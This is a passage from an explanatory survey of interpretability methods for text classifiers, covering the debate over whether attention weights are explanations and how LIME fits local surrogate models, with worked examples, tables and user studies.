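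Jain and Wallace acknowledge a weakness in Kendall's τ. An average IMDB review of 179 words has almost 16,000 word pairs, and many consist of two words that hardly matter, so their order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace answer that the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agree with each other better than attention agrees with either, by 0.2 or more on average. Mohankumar and colleagues instead used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the words with large values. For an ordinary LSTM, they found average correlations between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, but only 0.55 on Yelp and 0.43 on Amazon. They trained their own networks, so their figures are not directly comparable with Jain and Wallace's, but the results suggest that τ is very low on 20 Newsgroups largely because of unimportant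 words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing. But a low correlation shows only that two measures disagree. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients and leave-one-out are not the "ground truth", and that nobody has established how high the correlation would have to be.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested the other requirement by keeping a trained network's hidden states unchanged, shuffling the attention weights among the words 100 times and recording the median change in the output. For two categories, they measured this change as the difference in predicted probability. The network gave one negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with the largest attention weight on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Shuffling also had little effect on the output for many other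 texts, including some in which a single word had a large share of the attention.

For each text, Jain and Wallace then used an optimiser to move the attention weights as far as possible from the originals while penalising any change of more than 0.01 in the output. They measured the distance by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that give weight to entirely different words. The divergence often came close to this maximum. In the film review, the optimiser moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the output, and that a heat map highlighting "waste" is therefore misleading.

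The toy review shows how this can happen. Suppose that the context encoder has spread the meaning of "not good" over all three hidden states, so that each of them contributes a score of −2 towards "positive". The weighted average is then

0.09 × (−2) + 0.24 × (−2) + 0.67 × (−2) = −2

and the probability of positive is 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 0.12. Since the weights must sum to 1, every other set of weights gives −2 and 0.12 as well. All the attention could be on "service", and the prediction would be the same.

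Without a context encoder, the words would have different scores, such as 0 for "service", −4 for "not" and 2 for "good". The original weights would then give an average of 0.38 and a probability of 0.59. Swapping the weights of "not" and "good" would lower the average to −2.2 and the probability to 0.10, which would reverse the prediction.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, looked for this effect in trained LSTMs. They ran each hidden state through the final layer by itself, as if it had all the attention. In one SST example, most words, including those with no sentiment of their own, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. Across correctly classified texts, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89 on AG News and 0.71 on SST, where 0.5 would be neutral. The average was 0.63 on IMDB and 0.57 on Anemia, so the spreading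 is much weaker in long documents.

Attention weights also matter more in some cases than the film review suggests. In the Diabetes data, a few words are strong signs that the patient has the disease, and shuffling the weights for those patients changes the prediction a lot. Tutek and Šnajder measured the effect of shuffling with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of true positives that the network finds. Shuffling the weights on the whole IMDB test set lowered F1 from 88.3 to 74.9, but on AG News it fell by only 3.9 points.

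### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the network. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the network's other parameters. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and chose new weights for each text separately. They did not show that any trained network would produce such weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter do not accept the new heat maps as equally good explanations. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their attention layer might be unlikely to produce the new weights.

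This is a good reason not to treat "was" as an explanation of the film review's classification, because the network never gave "was" that weight. It is a weaker argument against the shuffling test, which does not need the shuffled weights to explain anything. If almost any weights would have given the same output, the particular weights the network computed made little difference to it.

The other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Attention may provide an explanation even if it is not the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a two-category classifier reduces perhaps 179 attention weights to a single number, and many sets of weights give the same number, even if the hidden states are very different. With the scores of 0, −4 and 2 above, weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 give an average of −1, and so do weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. An optimiser that can adjust each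 text's weights separately is therefore almost certain to find alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling had much more effect in a question-answering task based on CNN news articles, where the output is one of many possible answers.

The strength of this objection depends on why the alternatives work. A review may call a film both "boring" and "a waste of time", and either remark may be enough to classify it. Pointing to only one is then incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace would prefer the network to highlight both, though they accept that some people will be satisfied with a sufficient explanation. In the toy review, however, attention on "service" works only because the hidden state for "service" contains information about the other two words, so telling a user that the classifier relied on "service" would be wrong. Neither the shuffling test nor the search can distinguish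 these cases.

### Four tests of trained attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same kind of LSTM. They first trained networks with uniform weights, as Yang and colleagues had done in 2016, to see whether attention was needed at all. On AG News the F1 score was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with attention, and on 20 Newsgroups it was 0.934 and 0.942. They excluded both datasets from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes Jain and Wallace's most striking correlation, which was on 20 Newsgroups. But a user who sees only the heat map from such a network cannot tell that the network hardly needs attention.

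They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much attention weights vary in ordinary training. An alternative set of weights is surprising only if it differs by more than this. On SST, the networks gave similar attention weights to the same texts. For Diabetes patients without the disease, the weights varied widely between networks, so Jain and Wallace's success in finding very different weights for these patients is less impressive.

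Next they used attention weights as a guide for a simpler model, which processes each word separately and knows nothing about its neighbours. They fixed the weights with which this model averages the words and trained the rest of it. If the LSTM's attention had picked out useful words, the simple model should do well with it. The table gives F1 scores, with the adversarial weights taken from the fourth test:

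| Dataset | LSTM, own attention | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, own attention | Simple model, LSTM's attention | Simple model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

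The simple model performed better on all four datasets with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, and on IMDB it did as well as the LSTM. This is strong evidence against the idea that attention weights are arbitrary. It shows that the weights identify words that are useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words. The LSTM may have used information that had spread to other hidden states, and the simple model cannot reveal this because it lacks those states. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the result as a measure of importance that does not depend on the model.

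The fourth test is a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. Instead of choosing weights for each text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new network, the adversary, to imitate the original network's predictions while attending to different words:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ rewards the adversary more for attention that differs from the original model's. The adversary uses one set of learned parameters for the whole dataset, so its attention must differ in a consistent way across examples. On IMDB, an adversary with λ set to 0 imitated the original, with an average difference in predictions of 0.011 and an attention distance of 0.04. Another reached a distance of 0.41 with a difference in predictions of only 0.014, and its F1 score of 0.906 was as good as the original's. At a distance of 0.69, almost the maximum, the difference in predictions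 rose to 0.038 and the F1 score fell to 0.888.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, although they think searching separately for each text made it look considerably easier than it is. On SST, the adversary could change its attention almost without limit without affecting its predictions. They say this should make researchers hesitate to look to attention for the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a network.

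Wiegreffe and Pinter's main reply is that the adversary's weights are poor guides for the simple model. On IMDB, the adversary itself had an F1 score of 0.905, but its weights gave the simple model a score of only 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention learns something meaningful in ordinary training that an adversary cannot easily fake. The same scores also show that a network can classify reviews very well while its attention weights emphasize unhelpful words. On Anemia, however, the adversarial weights were as good a guide as the originals, which they attribute to a handful of telltale words that the adversary could not avoid.

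Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversary test but were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. An adversary that has to match the original network's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same words. Without knowing which words are good evidence in each text, nobody can tell whether a set of weights far from the original ones is a bad explanation or another good one.

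### Networks with more faithful attention

If the problem is that the hidden states all contain the same information, one remedy is to make them different. Mohankumar and colleagues did this in two ways. Their diversity LSTM is trained with a penalty for similar hidden states. As it computes each hidden state, their orthogonal LSTM removes the part that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier ones. For example, if the earlier states add up to (2, 0) and the new state is (3, 1), the network keeps only (0, 1).

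Both versions pass Jain and Wallace's shuffling test much better than an ordinary LSTM, because shuffling the weights changes their output. The diversity LSTM's attention also agrees better with gradients. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp and from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a generator like Lei and colleagues' to find a short set of words sufficient for the prediction. On IMDB, these words received 47 per cent of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 76 per cent of the diversity LSTM's.

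The accuracy figures suggest that the remedy has a price on some datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM (%) | Diversity LSTM (%) | Orthogonal LSTM (%) | Model without context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Amazon | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 |

The new networks keep most of the advantage of using context on Yelp and Amazon. On SST they do no better than a model that ignores context, and on IMDB only slightly better, so their more faithful attention is less of an achievement on those two datasets.

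Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each hidden state close to its own word. One of their methods, tying, adds a penalty for the squared distance between a hidden state and its word vector. Another hides 15 per cent of the words during training and makes the network predict them from the hidden states. With tying, shuffling the attention weights on IMDB lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 without it, while F1 with the unshuffled weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. Because the reviews, and the repeated evidence in them, are the same in both cases, the difference suggests that much of the ordinary network's insensitivity to its weights came from the encoder and not from the reviews. Attaching the word vector to the hidden state hardly helped, perhaps because the final layer can still rely on the part that contains the context.

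Tutek and Šnajder do not consider their methods sufficient. A prediction can depend more on attention without depending on the right words, and most of their datasets have no human annotations to check this against. The effect may also weaken in larger networks. With three LSTM layers instead of one, shuffling the weights on IMDB lowered the tied network's score by 21.3 points and the ordinary network's by only 1.4. They call these results preliminary because they did not tune the larger networks.

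Later work has often aimed at plausibility instead. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) tests three methods, which concentrate attention on fewer words, guide it by a rule of thumb, or train it on human annotations. All three make the attention weights more plausible to some degree, but some instructions to annotators led to worse classification, and the context encoder was again crucial. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) trained four transformers to direct more attention to words that annotators had marked. The average F1 score improved in six to eight of 14 tasks, depending on the transformer. However, each average came from only three training runs, and for three of the four transformers the improvements were consistent in less than half of the cases. If the marked words were the ones these models need for classification,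 training on them should help more often.

Weights can also contain information unrelated to importance. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) describes one attempt to correct this by starting training with random attention and giving some training examples more influence than others. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes in its summary of the debate that researchers have found a way to train networks to produce deceptive attention weights.

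*Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) leaves the attention weights unchanged but multiplies each item's attention-weighted contribution by a learned gate, which determines how much of it reaches the prediction. In one test, the average gate was 0.89 for passages that supported an answer and about 0.5 for passages included as distractors. Yu and Ha were trying to improve predictions rather than explain them, but the gates show that a passage can receive attention without deserving much influence.

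*Reading Why* goes further and rebuilds the transformer, including its attention, so that its word scores add up exactly to the probability of the predicted class above a fixed baseline, provided that certain totals in the calculation are held constant. On sentence pairs, the new network was about as accurate as an ordinary transformer of the same size (77.5 per cent against 76.6). Deleting its top-scored word changed its answer in 44 per cent of pairs, while deleting the top word according to a gradient method changed the ordinary transformer's answer in 31 to 32 per cent. But these scores come from gradients, and the new network's attention weights account for its answers less well. Leave-one-out did better than these scores in the same deletion test, so scores that add up exactly do not always rank words best.

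### Theory of when attention can explain

Experiments on particular networks cannot settle how attention behaves in general, so some researchers have studied simpler models mathematically. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analyse a single-layer transformer with several attention heads. Each head multiplies a positive or negative score for every word by the word's attention weight and adds up the results, and the model's output is the average over the heads. The weights alone leave out the sign and size of the scores, which is the problem seen earlier with "brilliant" in the negative film review. In their example, attention ranked "popular" first, while all the other methods they compared, including LIME and gradients, ranked another word higher. They conclude that post hoc methods can capture more useful information than the weights alone.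 Their model is much simpler than a practical transformer, but attention weights would still have no sign in a model with more layers.

A network can classify perfectly while attending to the wrong place. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built artificial inputs of nine segments, only one of which determined the category, so they could check whether the network gave that segment the most attention. In one experiment with three categories, the network was 100 per cent accurate but attended to the right segment only about 67 per cent of the time. It had learned to find the relevant segment for two categories and treated the third category's segment as background. Similarly, a review classifier could look for complaints and label a review as positive when it finds none. In positive reviews, its attention would then fall on irrelevant words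 even though its predictions were correct.

The same failure occurred when the attention component was too simple to separate the informative segments from the rest. It also occurred when the classifier was powerful enough to work from a nearly uniform average, because training then did little to improve the attention. Training methods that concentrate attention on fewer segments helped.

Results for some restricted cases are more favourable. For example, *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* proves that attention without a context encoder selects the word that determines the label. The proof assumes that every text contains exactly one such word, that this word never occurs in texts with the other label, and that all other words are equally common under both labels. Even then, attention may also select some irrelevant words unless a further condition holds.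 Trained two-layer transformers showed a similar pattern on IMDB and Yelp reviews, which do not meet these assumptions. The theorem concerns words that predict the label across the whole dataset, so it would not explain an unusual prediction.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked whether the hidden states with the most attention contain the most information about the output. They grouped the hidden states from many texts by attention rank and estimated the mutual information between each group and the output, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. With a bidirectional LSTM and the kind of attention used by Yang and colleagues, higher-ranked groups consistently tended to contain more information, except when the weights were nearly equal. This is evidence that attention is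 meaningful on average, but weak evidence about any single text. The estimates are also for hidden states rather than words, and the hidden state for "service" may be informative only because it carries information from "not good".

### What survives under each definition

The two 2019 papers disagree less about their results than about what an explanation has to do. If it must be the one faithful account of why the network made its prediction, attention does not qualify in networks with a context encoder, as Wiegreffe and Pinter accept. They also accept that, under this definition, Jain and Wallace are right to require that different attention weights produce different predictions, since we cannot understand a network from its weights if very different weights can give the same output.

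Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of alternatives is no objection to it. But they also say that only human evaluation can establish plausibility, and neither paper includes any. Later evidence is not very encouraging. Mohankumar and colleagues found large amounts of attention on punctuation, and *Concept Graph Convolutions* cites a study by Akula and Zhu in which attention did not increase people's trust compared with other methods.

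The claim that attention gives a partial but faithful explanation falls between these definitions. It is true of the attention layer, because the weights determine how much each hidden state counts in the average. Whether it is also true of the words depends on the network, so it has to be tested for each network. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a legal case, uses Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can be one explanation among several. It also removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the predictions change.

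Such a test has to concern the output that the user wants explained. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (2026) examines a network that forecasts when demand will peak. The network's attention followed a consistent pattern and became almost uniform when the weather data stopped varying, so the attention clearly responded to the input. The forecast peaks were close to the real ones, but the attention peaks were much further away and would have been a wrong explanation of the forecast's timing.

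## Ribeiro et al.: a simple local model fitted around one prediction

Attention weights are hard to interpret because their effect depends on the rest of the network. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem with LIME, a method that uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of a text, and that model is the explanation. The method works the same way for any classifier, including neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees).

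A LIME coefficient estimates how much a word's presence changes the classifier's output in texts close to the original. It differs from an attention weight in that the classifier does not compute it, and the estimate can be wrong.

### Imitating the classifier near one text

Ribeiro et al. accept that an explanation cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They ask instead for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match the classifier's behaviour on texts similar to the one being explained. A simple model may do this even if it would be useless as an imitation of the whole classifier. In their illustration, the boundary between two categories is an irregular curve, and a straight line follows the curve near the text but not elsewhere.

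They define the explanation as the solution to a minimisation problem:

explanation = the g with the smallest L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

- f is the classifier's probability for one category
- g is a candidate simple model
- π is a weight that is larger for texts closer to the original
- L measures how badly g reproduces f on the nearby texts
- Ω measures how complex g is

A more detailed g can lower L but raises Ω, so the formula trades accuracy against simplicity. In principle g could be a decision tree, with its depth as Ω. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models with at most K words. They set Ω to infinity for any model with more than K words, so the trade-off becomes a fixed limit on length. For L they use the squared error, weighted by closeness:

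L = the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all perturbed texts z

If g is off by 0.2 on a text with weight 1, this adds 0.04 to L. The same error on a text with weight 0.25 adds only 0.01.

### From deleted words to coefficients

For one text and one category, the algorithm has six steps:

1. LIME represents the text as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per distinct word. The full text is all ones.
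2. It picks a random number of words, deletes that many at random, and repeats this thousands of times.
3. It runs each perturbed text through the classifier and records the probability of the category.
4. It gives each perturbed text the weight exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is the cosine distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It chooses K words with Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A strong penalty makes every coefficient zero, and LIME relaxes it until K words have entered the model.
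6. It fits a new linear model to those K words by weighted least squares, without the Lasso penalty, and shows the coefficients to the user.

Ribeiro's April 2016 blog post *LIME* gives the example "I hate this movie", whose perturbed versions include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". The classifier may first turn these texts into word vectors, but the explanation still uses words such as "hate".

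LIME could instead fit the simple model to real texts from the training data. In an interview for Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, Ribeiro said it makes up new texts because it then needs only the classifier and a single text, and because the new texts break up regularities in the data. If two words always occur together in real texts, LIME has to delete one and keep the other to show which of them the classifier uses.

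The running time depends on the number of perturbed texts and how long the classifier takes to process each one. With 5,000 perturbed texts, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Running a large language model on that many texts takes more computation.

### The toy review under LIME

With the toy classifier from the beginning, the review "service not good" is short enough to try every deletion instead of sampling. There are eight ways to keep or delete three words, but "service" has no effect, so its coefficient is 0 and the table needs only the four combinations of the other two words:

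| Remaining text | Classifier's probability of positive | Fit with equal weights | Weight for closeness | Fit with closeness weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| service not good | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.19 |
| service good | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| service not | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| service | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

With equal weights, each word's coefficient is the classifier's average output for texts with the word minus its average output for texts without it. For "not", these averages are 0.3 and 0.7, so the coefficient is −0.40. For "good", both averages are 0.5, so the coefficient is 0. The fitted model is 0.7 − 0.40 × "not", where "not" is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. It predicts 0.3 for the full review, whereas the classifier gives 0.1.

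The closeness weights in the table halve each time one of these two words is deleted. Fitting with these weights changes the coefficients to −0.53 for "not" and −0.13 for "good". The local model's prediction for the full review improves to 0.19, but its prediction for the text without both words rises from 0.7 to 0.86, further from the classifier's 0.5. This trade-off is acceptable because LIME is designed to be most accurate near the original text.

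Neither model fits exactly, because "good" affects the classifier differently depending on whether "not" is present. An exact formula for the toy classifier is

probability of positive = 0.5 + 0.4 × "good" − 0.8 × "not" × "good"

A linear model cannot represent the last term, which applies only if both words are present, so it has to divide the −0.8 between the two words' coefficients. With equal weights, each word gets −0.4, which cancels the 0.4 that "good" has on its own. A user would then conclude that "good" doesn't matter, although deleting it from the review raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

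In general, if each deletion multiplies a text's weight by w, the coefficient for "not" is −0.8 ÷ (1 + w). As w approaches 0, the coefficients approach −0.8 for "not" and −0.4 for "good", which are the changes from deleting each word alone. The kernel width therefore affects what the coefficients mean. With a narrow kernel, they measure the effect of deleting a single word, and with a wide one, they average that effect over texts in which many other words are missing too.

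The limit on length matters as well. With K set to 1, Lasso would select "not" and the user would never see "good".

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) show the same effect in a trained network. An LSTM classified "This is not bad." as positive, and LIME gave positive coefficients to both "not" and "bad". They explain that only the combination of the two words produces the prediction. A user who read each coefficient separately would conclude that this classifier treats "bad" as praise.

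Even so, the coefficients have a sign, which attention weights lack. In the negative film review with the word "brilliant", LIME could show that the word counted against the prediction.

### What the released software does differently

The LIME package, the software that most people use, departs from the 2016 algorithm in several details. According to its documentation, it generates 5,000 texts and reports ten words by default. It normally chooses the words without Lasso. For up to six words, it adds one word at a time to the model. For more than six, it fits a model with all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit uses ridge regression, which slightly shrinks the coefficients.

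By default, the package deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so a review containing "good food" and "not good service" loses both uses of "good". Users can make it treat each position separately, and it then replaces words with a placeholder instead of removing them. The documentation recommends this option only for classifiers that use word order, such as the LSTM and the GRU.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe how the package samples and weights texts in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. If a text has d distinct words, the package draws the number of deletions uniformly between 1 and d, so on average about half the words are missing. The weight of a perturbed text depends only on the share of words deleted. With the default kernel width, their formula gives a weight of 0.98 to a text that has lost a tenth of its words, 0.50 to one that has lost half and 0.02 to one that has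 lost nine tenths. "Local" therefore includes texts very different from the original. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width.

These defaults have an odd effect on the toy review. The full review is only one of the 5,000 texts, because every other text has at least one deletion. Ignoring random variation, the coefficients are about −0.47 for "not", +0.14 for "service" and −0.07 for "good". So "service", which the classifier ignores, appears to matter more than "good". This happens because the only common sample with both "not" and "good" is "not good", which lacks "service". It scores 0.1, so the absence of "service" goes together with a low probability. In a long text, the same distortion is spread thinly over many words, but the toy review shows that a coefficient can reflect the sampling scheme as well as the classifier.

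### The newsgroup classifier

The best-known use of LIME on text concerns a classifier that was accurate for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between two categories, to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism by their individual words. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a dataset of posts to online discussion groups. The SVM classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly.

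LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues then found that "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training texts, and that 99 per cent of those texts were labelled atheism.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in their paper on Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME), report the same problem in a random forest with an accuracy of 92.4 per cent. They explain that testing did not expose it because "Posting" also appears in almost 20 per cent of the test messages, but only twice in messages about Christianity. A classifier that uses this accidental pattern therefore scores well on both the training and test data.

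For one message, the random forest gave atheism a probability of 0.57, and LIME's coefficients for "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12. The simple model therefore predicts that deleting both words will lower the probability to 0.31. The blog post *LIME* reports that the forest's probability falls to about that level. This is direct evidence for the explanation of that message, because it checks the simple model's prediction against the classifier's behavior.

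Removing the headers does not solve the problem, because the classifier then relies on the names of people who posted often. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the name "Keith" appears in 12 per cent of the atheism messages and that nobody called Keith posted in the Christianity group.

To find out how well such classifiers work elsewhere, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each of the two subjects. They compared the original SVM with one trained on a cleaned version of the messages, from which they had removed many of the words that would not generalise:

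| Training data | Accuracy on the original test messages (%) | Accuracy on the new web pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0 | 57.3 |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6 | 69.0 |

Guessing would get half of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned little that was useful outside the newsgroups. It also scored higher than the cleaned classifier on the test messages, despite doing worse on the web pages. The cleaned classifier's accuracy is still almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on the test messages, perhaps because some accidental clues remained or because people write differently on web pages.

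A fault of this kind is hard to notice by reading the dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and did not spot the problem. LIME's explanation only pointed to suspicious words, and the counts and web pages proved the fault. But without the explanation, nobody would have had much reason to count "Posting".

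### Choosing examples that represent the whole model

Each explanation describes a single prediction, and a user who wants to judge the whole classifier cannot read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, which chooses a small number of texts whose explanations cover the words that matter most. SP stands for "submodular pick". A measure is submodular if adding a text to a collection never increases the measure by more than adding the same text to a smaller part of that collection.

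SP-LIME first explains every candidate text and arranges the results in a table W, with a row for each text and a column for each word. Each entry is the absolute value of the word's coefficient, or 0 if the word is not in the explanation. The overall importance of a word is the square root of its column total:

importance of word j = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations, with each word counted once. SP-LIME looks for the set of at most B texts with the highest coverage.

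A made-up table for four messages shows the effect:

| Message | Posting | Host | God | Bible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Importance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Message A comes first because it covers the most, 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Message B has the next highest coverage on its own, but it would add nothing because "Posting" is already covered. Message C adds 0.3, so it comes second. With room for two messages, the user sees the header words and "God" instead of "Posting" twice.

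Finding the best set exactly is impractical with many texts, so at each step SP-LIME adds the text that increases coverage the most. Because coverage is submodular, this method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

The table stores only the absolute value of each coefficient, not its sign. If "good" raises the probability of a positive label in most reviews but lowers it after "not", SP-LIME counts the word as covered once it has picked either kind of example. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a flexible model may use a word differently depending on the other words, so local explanations may be inconsistent with one another. The measure also favours words that matter in many texts. When the Data Skeptic interviewer asked about fraud detection, where the important cases are rare, Ribeiro called SP-LIME a start and said the problem still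 needed work.

### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the words a classifier relies on. They trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, 2,000 of each. The models used at most ten words for any review, so the researchers knew which words mattered. They had LIME name ten words too, and measured recall, the share of the important words that LIME found. Recall was over 90 per cent for both types of classifier and both kinds of review.

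A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees. Removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can detect combinations of words that affect the prediction.

The recall test is a reasonable but easy check. A sparse logistic regression is close to the kind of model that LIME fits, and neither classifier in the test resembles a recurrent network. Recall also ignores the signs and sizes of the coefficients. With K set to 2, LIME would pass on the toy review if it picked "not" and "good", even if a user could not tell from the coefficients how the two words work together.

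In another test, the experimenters declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, as a stand-in for things like message headers. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if deleting those words changed it. A simulated user saw only the explanation, subtracted the untrustworthy words from LIME's linear model and distrusted the prediction if the model's answer changed. Another simulated user did the same with Parzen, a method that fits a single approximation to the classifier across all texts and takes its gradient at the text in question. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for identifying trustworthy predictions:

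| Reviews and classifier | Random words | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbours | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Books, random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books, SVM | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
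| DVDs, random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DVDs, SVM | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

LIME had the highest score in every row, but its wide lead over the greedy and random methods comes partly from the rules of the test. Neither of those methods estimates how much a word contributes, so their simulated users distrusted a prediction if even one untrustworthy word appeared in the explanation. If a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, ten random words have about a 94 per cent chance of including at least one, so the user distrusts nearly every prediction. Parzen is the fairer comparison, and LIME's lead over it ranges from 1.9 to 12.6 points.

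The random forest in this test averages word vectors, so readers can't interpret its features, yet LIME still scored about 96. But the test suits LIME particularly well, because it defines trustworthiness by how the prediction changes when words are deleted, and LIME fits its linear model to that kind of change.

The last simulation was about choosing between two classifiers. The experimenters added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10 per cent of the texts in one category and 20 per cent in the other, so it looked informative. In the test data it appeared in 10 per cent of both. They trained pairs of random forests until they found two whose validation accuracies differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5. A simulated user looked at a few explanations, marked any artificial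 words in them as untrustworthy and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on those words.

Across 800 runs, simulated users picked the better classifier more often with LIME than with the greedy method, and most often with SP-LIME. SP-LIME's advantage over LIME with randomly chosen texts was largest when users saw only a few examples. Parzen was barely better than random. The simulated users recognised every artificial word on sight, which real users could not be expected to do.

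### Tests with people

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between the two newsgroup SVMs. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for six messages side by side, with six words per explanation, and said which classifier would work better in the real world. The study used 100 workers for each combination of explanation method and way of choosing messages.

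With SP-LIME, 89 per cent of the workers correctly chose the cleaned classifier. Anyone who relied on accuracy on the test messages would have chosen the other one. Workers did worse when the messages were selected at random, and worse with greedy explanations than with LIME, but a majority chose correctly in every version.

The result shows that explanations can help people spot a serious fault. It is weaker evidence that the coefficients are accurate, because a worker only had to notice that one classifier's lists were full of words like "Posting". As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, better decisions do not establish that the explanations behind them are faithful. The simulated tests are better evidence of faithfulness, though they used simpler classifiers.

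In another experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse SVM. Each worker saw explanations of ten messages, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The experimenters deleted those words from the training data and trained the classifier again. Ten workers in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five new workers then repeated the process on each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a final round produced 250.

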